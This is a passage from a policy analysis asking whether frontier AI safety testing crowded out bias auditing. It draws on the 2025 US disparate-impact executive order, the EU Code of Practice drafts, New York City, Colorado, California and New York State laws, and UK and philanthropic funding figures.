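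On 23 April 2025, Trump signed an executive order that aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). The administration argues that the doctrine presumes unlawful discrimination merely because groups have different outcomes, even when nobody intended to discriminate (Orrick, *Executive order targets disparate-impact liability, promotes meritocracy*, 2025).

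Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing every statute and regulation that includes disparate impact liability. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that this extends well beyond employment. Trump also told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules. According to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025), he withdrew earlier presidential approval of rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money, and had the attorney general start repealing or amending them.

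The executive order on disparate impact matters more for bias audits than anything that happened at NIST. An employer who buys a CV-ranking program rarely intends it to reject women, and an audit measures the program's effects, not anyone's intentions. An impact ratio of 0.60 is therefore mainly useful in court as evidence of disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised that doctrine in 1971 and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, so an executive order cannot abolish it. But employers now have less reason to fear a federal investigation, which gives them less reason to pay for an audit.

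Both 2025 orders shift attention from effects to intentions. One restricts liability for unintended disparities, and the other prohibits developers from deliberately building in slant. Neither leaves much of a federal role for an auditor who finds that a program unintentionally harms one group.

### A common cause with unequal results

A common political cause explains these events better than displacement does. The Republican platform attacked Biden's order as a whole, NIST deleted safety and fairness from the same list on the same day, and the threatened dismissals would have affected virus testers as much as anyone. The administration also targeted fairness measures in areas where frontier auditing had no influence. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* reports that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to DEI, misinformation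 and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST had published that voluntary guide in January 2023, ten months before Bletchley, and the rules on disparate impact are decades older.

A common cause does not explain why security testing survived. It most likely survived because it served purposes the new administration already had, such as competing with China and protecting against attacks. Officials who saw fairness as ideology had no comparable use for it. The administration favoured one kind of audit over the other, which hurt bias work, but no public record shows money, staff or attention moving from one to the other in 2025.

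Critics of frontier auditing can answer that the damage was done in 2023 and 2024, when officials concentrated on catastrophe and left fairness as one item in a list of skills. With no team or published tests behind it, the item was easy to delete. The consortium's nine tasks and the tests of Claude support this view. So does ARIA's slow start, since its pilot addressed bias only through recipes.

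The rest of the evidence weakens this answer considerably. The Biden administration gave ARIA a broad remit and chose to ask the consortium's members for work on discrimination. More importantly, being well established did not protect fairness work elsewhere. Disparate-impact enforcement had statutes, regulations, specialist staff and half a century of case law, but within a hundred days of taking office Trump ordered agencies to scale it back. ARIA, which was small, new and technical, carried on. A large bias-testing team at the safety institute would probably have been a more conspicuous target.

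Any displacement at the American institute therefore had to occur in its first fifteen months, while its leaders could still choose what to test. They chose hacking and biology, but could have tested for discrimination as well. If they had published a method for finding discrimination in language models, later officials could have dismissed the testers but could not easily have withdrawn the method, and states, courts and employers could still be using it.

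## The EU Code of Practice: which risks developers must assess

The British and American institutes narrowed their testing with little public explanation. The European Union made a similar choice in the open, over four versions of one document, and the drafters gave reasons. That document is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies only to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers who sign the Code must identify the systemic risks of each such model. For every risk they identify, they write scenarios, run evaluations, monitor the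 model after release and decide whether the danger is acceptable. A risk they leave out gets none of this. Outside assessors may miss it too, because the third draft required them to examine only the risks that the developer had identified, as CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out. (CDT is the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.)

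### Discrimination in the four versions

The European Commission published the first draft in November 2024. The draft listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and "large-scale discrimination", meaning illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. A frontier developer would have had to assess the risk of discrimination through the same process as the risk of bioweapons.

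The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published a month later, still listed discrimination. The drafters cut the list to five risks by folding automated AI research into loss of human oversight. A model could discriminate on a large scale, for example, if many organisations used it to make high-stakes decisions about people, or if companies built products on it that inherited its bias. The draft put privacy violations, surveillance and AI-generated child sexual abuse images in a second tier of "additional" risks, which signatories had to consider when looking for further systemic risks.

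In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination into that second tier. They also relabelled the tier "optional", as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* notes. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories would select the risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". According to CDT, this meant developers had to assess an optional risk further only if it was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

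Under the final text of July 2025, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

| Version | Where discrimination stood | What a signatory had to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One of six listed risks | Treat it as systemic |
| December 2024 | One of five "selected" risks | Treat it as systemic |
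| March 2025 | On the optional list | Consider it, and assess it further only if it met the test for systemic risk |
| July 2025 | Within "fundamental rights", one of five broad types of risk | Consider that type, and assess discrimination fully only if it met the test |

One route therefore remains. Signatories must list the risks that their model could pose, drawing on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. A developer worried about bias in CV-ranking might put discrimination on the list, read the research and incident reports, conclude that older models are just as biased, and comply without ever testing for bias. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this a "fundamental rights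 gap" and doubt that developers or the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, will make much use of the indirect route.

### The objections

Most of the protest came after the third draft. In CDT's open letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaigners told Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, that the drafters had made protections for fundamental rights and against child sexual abuse material voluntary. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, thought the text had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the range of risks had narrowed and that the safeguards were much weaker than in the first draft. It compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards because so many vehicles depend on them.

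Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, had objected to the first draft in its comment *EU AI Act*, even though discrimination was still on the list. It warned that work on the listed categories would probably leave too few resources for risks better supported by recent evidence. This is the displacement claim applied to a developer's compliance budget. But Hugging Face also thought that testing a model without regard to its use might handle those risks badly, a problem that restoring discrimination to the list would not have solved.

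### The drafters' first reason: the definition of systemic risk

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. The drafters concluded that discrimination does not depend on high-impact capabilities, since much simpler systems discriminate too.

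Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read the word "specific". It could mean that a category of risk exists only in the most advanced models, but that would exclude almost everything, including cyberattacks, because older models can help with those too. It could mean that the level of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models. Or it could cover any risk from abilities that those models share with other models, such as writing text, which would include discrimination.

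Under the second reading, a risk is systemic only if it is greater in the new model than in older ones, so a harm can go unassessed because it is already common. Suppose an older model and a new one both produce an impact ratio of 0.60 when they rank job applicants. The disparity is large, but it is no larger in the new model, so the risk is not systemic. But if the older model raises a novice's chance of completing a step towards making a virus from 5% to 6%, and the new one raises it from 5% to 20%, that risk is systemic.

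Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second reading prevails, partly because the AI Office's own guidelines support it. Because they criticize the outcome, their conclusion is good evidence that the drafters had a respectable legal argument, but it does not show that the law left them no choice. The definition was the same in December 2024, when the drafters included discrimination in their list of risks even though one of their considerations was whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. The Act's preamble also mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models.

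CDT also challenged the factual premise, citing research that found larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even as they understand the dialect better. If that pattern holds for the newest models, discrimination could qualify under the second reading. CDT's broader argument was that a bias matters more in a model that thousands of products rely on, whether or not older models share it.

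Frontier risks do not appear to have pushed discrimination off the list, which had no fixed length, and the four risks that remain were all in the first draft. The committee also included people interested in social harms. Marietje Schaake, who had reported the call for "societal metrics" at Bletchley, chaired one of the working groups, and Anka Reuel, who later led the study of developers' social-impact evaluations, was a vice-chair. The main constraint, if there was one, was probably developers' willingness to accept duties. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension during the negotiations and note that including risks to rights would have made developers' costs harder to predict.

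Displacement more plausibly occurred in the definition than in the drafting. Legislators built the definition around the most advanced models, so harms that older models also cause fit it poorly. They could instead have based it on reach. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies its systemic-risk duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and expressly includes effects on fundamental rights. A rule for AI models could have done the same. Nobody knows whether legislators would have passed such a rule, but it is a more plausible alternative than a larger programme of bias work at the British institute, where there was no sign of one.

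### The drafters' second reason: separate rules for uses

The third draft justified the demotion by saying that other rules, including the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, were better suited to these risks. The most relevant are the rules for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit and education. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination provisions* (2025) confirms that these rules contain most of the Act's provisions on discrimination. The main requirement is to examine the data behind a high-risk system for biases that could affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

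This division of labour has much in its favour. When Coefficient Systems tested language models on CVs in Britain, the direction of the bias changed with the job. A general test by the developer might have missed that, whereas a company selling a tool for hiring engineers can test it on applications for engineering posts, and a black-box audit would be enough to do so.

CDT nevertheless found several gaps between the two sets of rules:

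- A product built on a frontier model may fall outside every high-risk category, in which case those rules do not apply. The chatbot in the British career-advice test, which posed as a teenager's friend, would probably be one.
- Makers of high-risk systems must manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through their own design or by giving users technical information. A bias inside someone else's model may be beyond their reach.
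- Developers had to record how they looked for bias in their training data, but the third draft did not require them to pass those records on to the companies building on the model.
- A separate duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights covers public authorities and only some private organisations.

The other laws the drafters cited provide only partial protection. The Digital Services Act applies to a model only when a very large platform or search engine uses it, and data protection law covers personal data, not unequal treatment in general.

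CDT also noted that developers might have to report discrimination that they never had to test for. The rules for models require developers to report serious incidents, which can include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The division of labour also depended on timing. When the drafters finished the Code in July 2025, the rules for general-purpose models were about to take effect, and those for high-risk uses such as hiring were due a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology law. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

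The new date for hiring, credit and education is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, stresses that they rolled back nothing already in force and added two practices to the Act's list of bans. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the dates for models, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* those for transparency. In early December 2026 the position was:

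| Obligation | Start date | In effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones | Yes |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Watermarking by systems already on the market in August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
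| Two newly banned practices | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 | No |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, moved from 2 August 2027 | No |

Under the original timetable, the Commission would have gained the power to enforce the rules for new models on the same day that the hiring rules began. Now the hiring rules begin 16 months later. A developer releasing a frontier model in December 2026 must assess whether it could help with a cyberattack. If another company turns that model into a CV-ranking tool, the AI Act does not yet require that company to check the tool for bias. Discrimination in hiring is still illegal, and a rejected applicant can still sue, but the applicant would first have to suspect that the tool was biased.

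Concern about frontier risk probably did not cause the delay. Lewis Silkin describes the omnibus as an attempt to reduce the regulatory burden and deal with practical difficulties in carrying out the Act. The model rules had already started to apply, so they had no approaching deadline to postpone. Although the omnibus gives companies more time before they must commission bias audits, it makes those audits easier in one respect. An auditor usually needs data on ethnicity to compare outcomes by ethnicity, and EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of that data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

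The drafters could not have known about the delay in July 2025, four months before the Commission proposed it. But they had relied on rules that were not yet in force, and keeping discrimination on the list until those rules took effect would have guarded against a postponement. This would have duplicated some work but added little burden.

The AI Office could still narrow the gap under the Code, because signatories must take account of relevant information from it when they list possible risks. If tests find that the newest models discriminate more than older ones, the AI Office could publish that evidence, and developers would then have difficulty dismissing the risk at the first stage. If the bias is only as bad as before, the definition would still be an obstacle. Hacker and colleagues propose amending the Act so that it defines systemic risk by the harm and sets separate criteria for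 which developers are large or advanced enough to carry the duties.

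## US state and city laws: bias audits and catastrophic-risk rules

The EU regulated frontier models and hiring tools in one statute. American states and cities wrote separate laws, each with its own sponsors and opponents, which makes it easier to see why some lasted and others did not. New York City and Colorado passed laws against discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, while California and New York State passed laws against catastrophes involving frontier models. By December 2026 both frontier laws were on the books, but Colorado had repealed its discrimination law before it ever applied, and New York City had a poor record of enforcing its own. The legislative history mostly points to causes other than displacement, although displacement could produce the same pattern.

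### What each law makes someone check

| | New York City's Local Law 144 | Colorado's 2024 AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An employer uses a tool that largely decides whom to hire or promote | A company makes or uses AI that is a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like | A developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500m a year | A frontier developer has revenue above $500m a year |
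| Duty | Pay for a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, for example through impact assessments and yearly reviews | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new model | Publish and follow a safety plan, and report incidents |
| Harm | Unequal selection or scoring by sex, race or ethnicity | Unlawful differential treatment or impact | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1bn in damage, from one incident | 100 or more deaths, or $1bn in damage (December 2025 version) |
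| Enforcement | City consumer and worker agency; up to $1,500 per violation per day | State attorney general; up to $20,000 per violation | State attorney general; up to $1m per violation | State attorney general; up to $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since July 2023 | Repealed in May 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

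Bias-audit laws and catastrophic-risk laws cover harms that barely overlap. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophe must come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. If a CV-ranking program wrongly rejected 100,000 women in a year, SB 53 would not treat that as a catastrophe, because the rejections would happen one at a time and cause no physical injury or property damage.

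New York's figure of 100 deaths comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which predates the law's final text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Colorado's definition of harm was much broader than either. Because the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered unlawful "impact" as well as treatment, companies had to guard against unintended disparities. They could do the checking themselves. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company that assessed its system, reviewed it every year and met several other conditions would be legally presumed to have taken reasonable care.

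Of the four laws, only New York City's requires an independent audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators then removed the requirement to meet opponents' objections, as the committee's *SB 53* (2025) records. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m and raised the revenue threshold from $100m to $500m. Developers must now explain how they approach using outside assessors and report how far outsiders were involved in testing each model, though they could apparently comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved.

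New York's law has a similar provision. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk among the subjects that a developer's safety plan must cover. So if frontier auditing took legislators' support away from bias auditing, neither state made frontier audits mandatory as a result.

### How New York City's audits worked out

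New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023 after two delays. That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job applicant might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that only 18 employers had posted a bias audit and 13 had posted the required notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

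The study's researchers warn against concluding that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool at all, or might use one but have decided that the law doesn't apply. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than anything else or lets it overrule other judgements, so two companies could use the same program and only one would need an audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

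In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below the 0.8 yardstick. But in a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then refused to publish it. Incentives help explain these refusals. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.40 can comply by publishing it, but the published figure might help a rejected applicant sue. Hiding the audit for a year would cost at most $547,500 in fines (365 days at $1,500 a day), and a discrimination case can cost far more. The published results are therefore poor evidence about the tools that New York employers use.

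Later researchers found more audits but also more problems with them. Metaxa (2025) and co-authors collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and had great difficulty locating and extracting the data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance appears to let an auditor merge data from different jobs and even different employers, which can hide disparities within each job. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men for one job, and 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men for another. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67. When the data are merged, 100 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men pass, so the ratio is 1.

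Enforcement did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, judged the city's system "ineffective" after reviewing its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to start investigations, yet 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible. The department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

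Frontier auditing is a very unlikely cause of these failures. The council and the agency had settled the law's scope, its reliance on complaints and its lack of a pass mark by April 2023, before the Bletchley summit made frontier testing a priority for governments. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reports that the drafters narrowed the law's scope late in the process, and quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann calling the result "absolutely toothless". The city agency regulates employers and shops, not AI developers, so its inspectors could not have been reassigned to test AI models for virus-related risks.

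The agency has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and favours aggressive enforcement. The city was strengthening the agency in the same year that the state prepared to apply the RAISE Act. This is slight evidence that bias-audit enforcement and catastrophic-risk regulation can grow together, though the agency has many other laws to enforce.

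### How Colorado lost its law

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the AI Act in May 2024 "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Opposition was already broad. A coalition of trade associations claimed to speak for thousands of companies in the state in a letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had argued that the costs of lawsuits and compliance would deter small businesses from using AI.

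Less than a month after signing the law, Polis promised to revise it in a letter with the attorney general, Phil Weiser, and the law's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez (State of Colorado, 2024). They wrote that companies had complained of "prohibitively high costs", that the law would reach businesses "of all sizes across all sectors", and that different rules in every state would hamper small technology firms. They proposed to concentrate on developers instead of smaller companies that only use their software, and to have the attorney general investigate discrimination after the fact, with less reliance on companies disclosing risks in advance. The second proposal would have removed much of the law's value for auditing, because an impact assessment is meant to find a disparity before an applicant has to complain about it.

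Legislators failed for two years to agree on the changes. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025) reports that they ended their spring 2025 session without revising or delaying the law. Polis put it on the agenda of a special session that August, which he had called mainly to close a $750m gap in the state budget. The state's cost of applying the law was also an issue, and Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* gives official estimates of between $2.5m and $6m a year.

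During the special session, Rodriguez offered to drop a requirement to tell rejected people which twenty personal characteristics had most influenced the decision, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. By Sunday night, consumer groups, unions, educators and some businesses seemed ready to accept a deal. It collapsed by Monday morning, mainly over how far developers and the companies using their products would be liable for discrimination. Rodriguez told the Senate that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability" (Colorado Sun, 2025). Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said that the deal "fell short" and that the state now had a chance to write clearer rules (Kiowa County Press). Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor, took her name off the bill in protest when it was reduced to delaying the law until 30 June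 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI, a frontier developer, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. It argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting some efforts to promote diversity. The federal government had already retreated from disparate-impact enforcement, and it was now opposing a state's law as well. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

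Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the new duties, which are due to begin on 1 January 2027. Companies must tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. Someone who gets an unfavourable decision can receive a plain explanation within 30 days, correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider it. Developers must document their tools' intended uses and known limitations. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

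The replacement helps individuals but removes nearly everything that resembled a bias audit. CFO Dive notes that it drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the required impact assessments and yearly reviews. If a tool rejects 70 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, each of the 70 women can now ask for an explanation and a human review, but the law doesn't require anyone to compare the two groups, so the disparity may never come to light. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, and the new one sets out how courts should divide the blame between a developer and the company using its product.

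Even this milder law met resistance. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* describes similar pressure from banking and technology groups. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that xAI's case might delay the new law as well. The Trump administration was still attacking the old law in July, two months after its repeal, when a federal proposal against state AI laws singled it out (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

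Federal pressure probably hastened the repeal, because the replacement appeared four days after the court's order. But it cannot be the original cause, because Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised in June 2024 to weaken the law. Joe Biden was president then, and his administration supported action against algorithmic discrimination. The law was also due to take effect on 30 June 2026, and the legislature would not normally have met again before then.

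### California's bills on automated decisions

California is a better place to look for displacement, because the same legislature considered both kinds of law at the same time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member, has repeatedly proposed rules for automated tools that make important decisions about people. Her first bill failed in committee in 2023, and her second, AB 2930, died without a final vote at the end of August 2024. In 2025 the Assembly passed another, AB 1018, which would require developers to evaluate how their systems perform, including whether they treat groups unequally. That September, the Senate postponed the bill to 2026. Within days of that decision, legislators gave SB 53 final approval.

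If AB 1018 and SB 53 were competing for floor time in September 2025, the frontier bill, SB 53, won. But the 2023 bill failed before California had a serious frontier bill, and in 2024 both kinds failed. AB 2930 died, and a month later Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a much stricter predecessor of SB 53. Bauer-Kahan evidently did not regard the two causes as rivals, since the Assembly committee she chaired approved SB 53 by ten votes to none when the bill still included independent audits.

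Two weeks after signing SB 53, which imposed a duty on a few very large developers, Newsom also vetoed SB 7, which would have imposed one on employers in general when they used automated systems to manage, discipline and dismiss workers. In his veto message, he objected that the bill's notice requirements would apply to any business using even the most innocuous tools.

California's regulators have done some of what the legislature did not. Rules that took effect in October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated hiring tools, and make an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant evidence in a dispute. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasing pressure on employers from state regulators. California employers therefore have a reason to commission bias audits, but no general duty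 to do so.

### Why the frontier laws passed

The gap in success between frontier laws and discrimination laws is smaller than it first appears, because weak laws of both kinds passed while demanding ones were vetoed, weakened or replaced. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which the Assembly committee called "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Colorado's 2024 Act passed the House by 41 votes to 22 but was replaced after two years, having never taken effect. Its replacement passed the House by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that in New York, Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it only after legislators agreed to change it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act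 to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10m and $30m to $1m and $3m.

Even so, the frontier laws kept their central duty and Colorado's did not. The biggest reason is probably that Colorado's law covered more businesses. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500m a year, which may be only a handful of firms. The legislature wrote into the text that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A typical state legislator has no frontier developer in the district but does have banks, hospitals, landlords and employers, and Colorado's law could have applied to all of them.

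The difference in compliance costs supports the same conclusion. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to do what they were already doing. Probably few Colorado employers were already writing impact assessments for their hiring software, so the state's discrimination law required many more companies to do something new and exposed them to liability if they did it badly.

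The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from that of cost, since companies lobby hardest against expensive rules. The named participants in Colorado blamed the technology industry more than anyone for the delay. Senator Julie Gonzales told colleagues that all of them had witnessed "the stunning brunt of AI leverage". Rodriguez and Gonzales supported regulation and had reason to blame their opponents, but the industry's own statements confirm that it wanted the delay. The industry also fought SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet demanded changes. But Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported SB 53, whereas another frontier developer sued Colorado.

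Federal pressure threatened both kinds of law but did more damage to the bias laws. An executive order that Trump signed in late 2025 suggested several ways to attack state AI laws, and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine thought the RAISE Act was an obvious candidate. But the Justice Department's argument against Colorado depended on the treatment of race and sex, so the department could hardly use it against a rule about bioweapons.

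Participants in Colorado described disputes about liability, cost and the definition of AI, and none said that a frontier bill had taken their time or their votes. Colorado's law would most likely have met the same opponents if nobody had proposed a frontier law. State legislators were also still interested in discrimination. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, described the RAISE Act as an exception because most state AI laws and bills concern subjects such as bias and discrimination. Other laws on AI at work have also passed. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has required employers since October 2026 to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved.

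The groups behind the laws overlap as well. Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, which work on AI safety, sponsored SB 53 along with Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Unions and other civil society groups supported the bill. New York now has a city law on biased hiring tools and a state law on catastrophic risk, with different agencies to enforce them.

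A light frontier law could still displace discrimination law in a subtler way. It lets a governor claim to have acted on AI at little cost to most businesses, which could make it easier to refuse a more expensive law on discrimination. Newsom's decisions in autumn 2025 fit this explanation, but they fit a simple reluctance to burden employers equally well. Polis showed the same reluctance in Colorado without having signed a frontier law.

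## Funding, and the shortage of audits in the Global South

Budgets give firmer evidence than legislators' motives do, because governments and foundations publish figures. In Britain and in American philanthropy, far more money goes to frontier risks than to discrimination, but there is almost no evidence that any funder moved money from discrimination to frontier risks. In poorer countries, outside auditors have examined very few of the AI systems in use, and this shortage of audits began before frontier auditing did.

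### The British budgets

In April 2023, six months before the Fairness Innovation Challenge opened, British ministers announced £100m for the taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes this as "initial start-up funding", in addition to £900m for computing. The taskforce was also supposed to help the economy adopt AI, so the £100m was not all for testing.

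The institute's budget for 2025/26 was £66m, according to research plans DSIT (2025) published that October. The ministry planned to provide £60m a year after that until 2029/30, enough to maintain the institute's existing work. A year later the government promised the institute another £120m, equal to two years of that planned budget, along with £100m for a new AI biosecurity laboratory (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

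The Fairness Innovation Challenge gave out a little over £465,000 in total. The institute spends that much in less than three days at its 2025/26 rate. The Bletchley summit cost DSIT £27.7m, about 60 times the Challenge's total, according to the department's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request.

These comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat, because they set the institute's whole budget against a Challenge figure that covers only grants. Other public money also went to related subjects. UKRI, the national research funding agency, supports two programmes on responsible AI, Responsible AI UK and BRAID, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Clark, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute itself set aside £8.5m for grants on risks to society, and Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the first £4m was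 for about 20 projects. The institute invited proposals on social bias, among other subjects, so some of that money could have gone to work on discrimination.

The Challenge and the institute both depended on DSIT for funding. But the institute's growth did not shrink the Challenge, which paid out more than it had first advertised. DSIT could also easily have afforded a second round alongside the institute. It planned to spend £58.5bn on research and development in the four years to 2029/30. The institute's share of that is about 0.4%, and another Challenge of the same size would have taken less than a thousandth of 1%. Ministers announced no second round, which suggests they did not much want one and points to neglect rather than displacement.

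### Philanthropic money

The largest private funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people and organisations into the field) rose from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1bn in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone.

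The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, puts Coefficient's 2025 total at about $400m by counting published grants from two of the foundation's funds. Adding the bulletin's estimates for other funders gives roughly $550m for 2025 and $1.8bn for 2026. Many of these estimates are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

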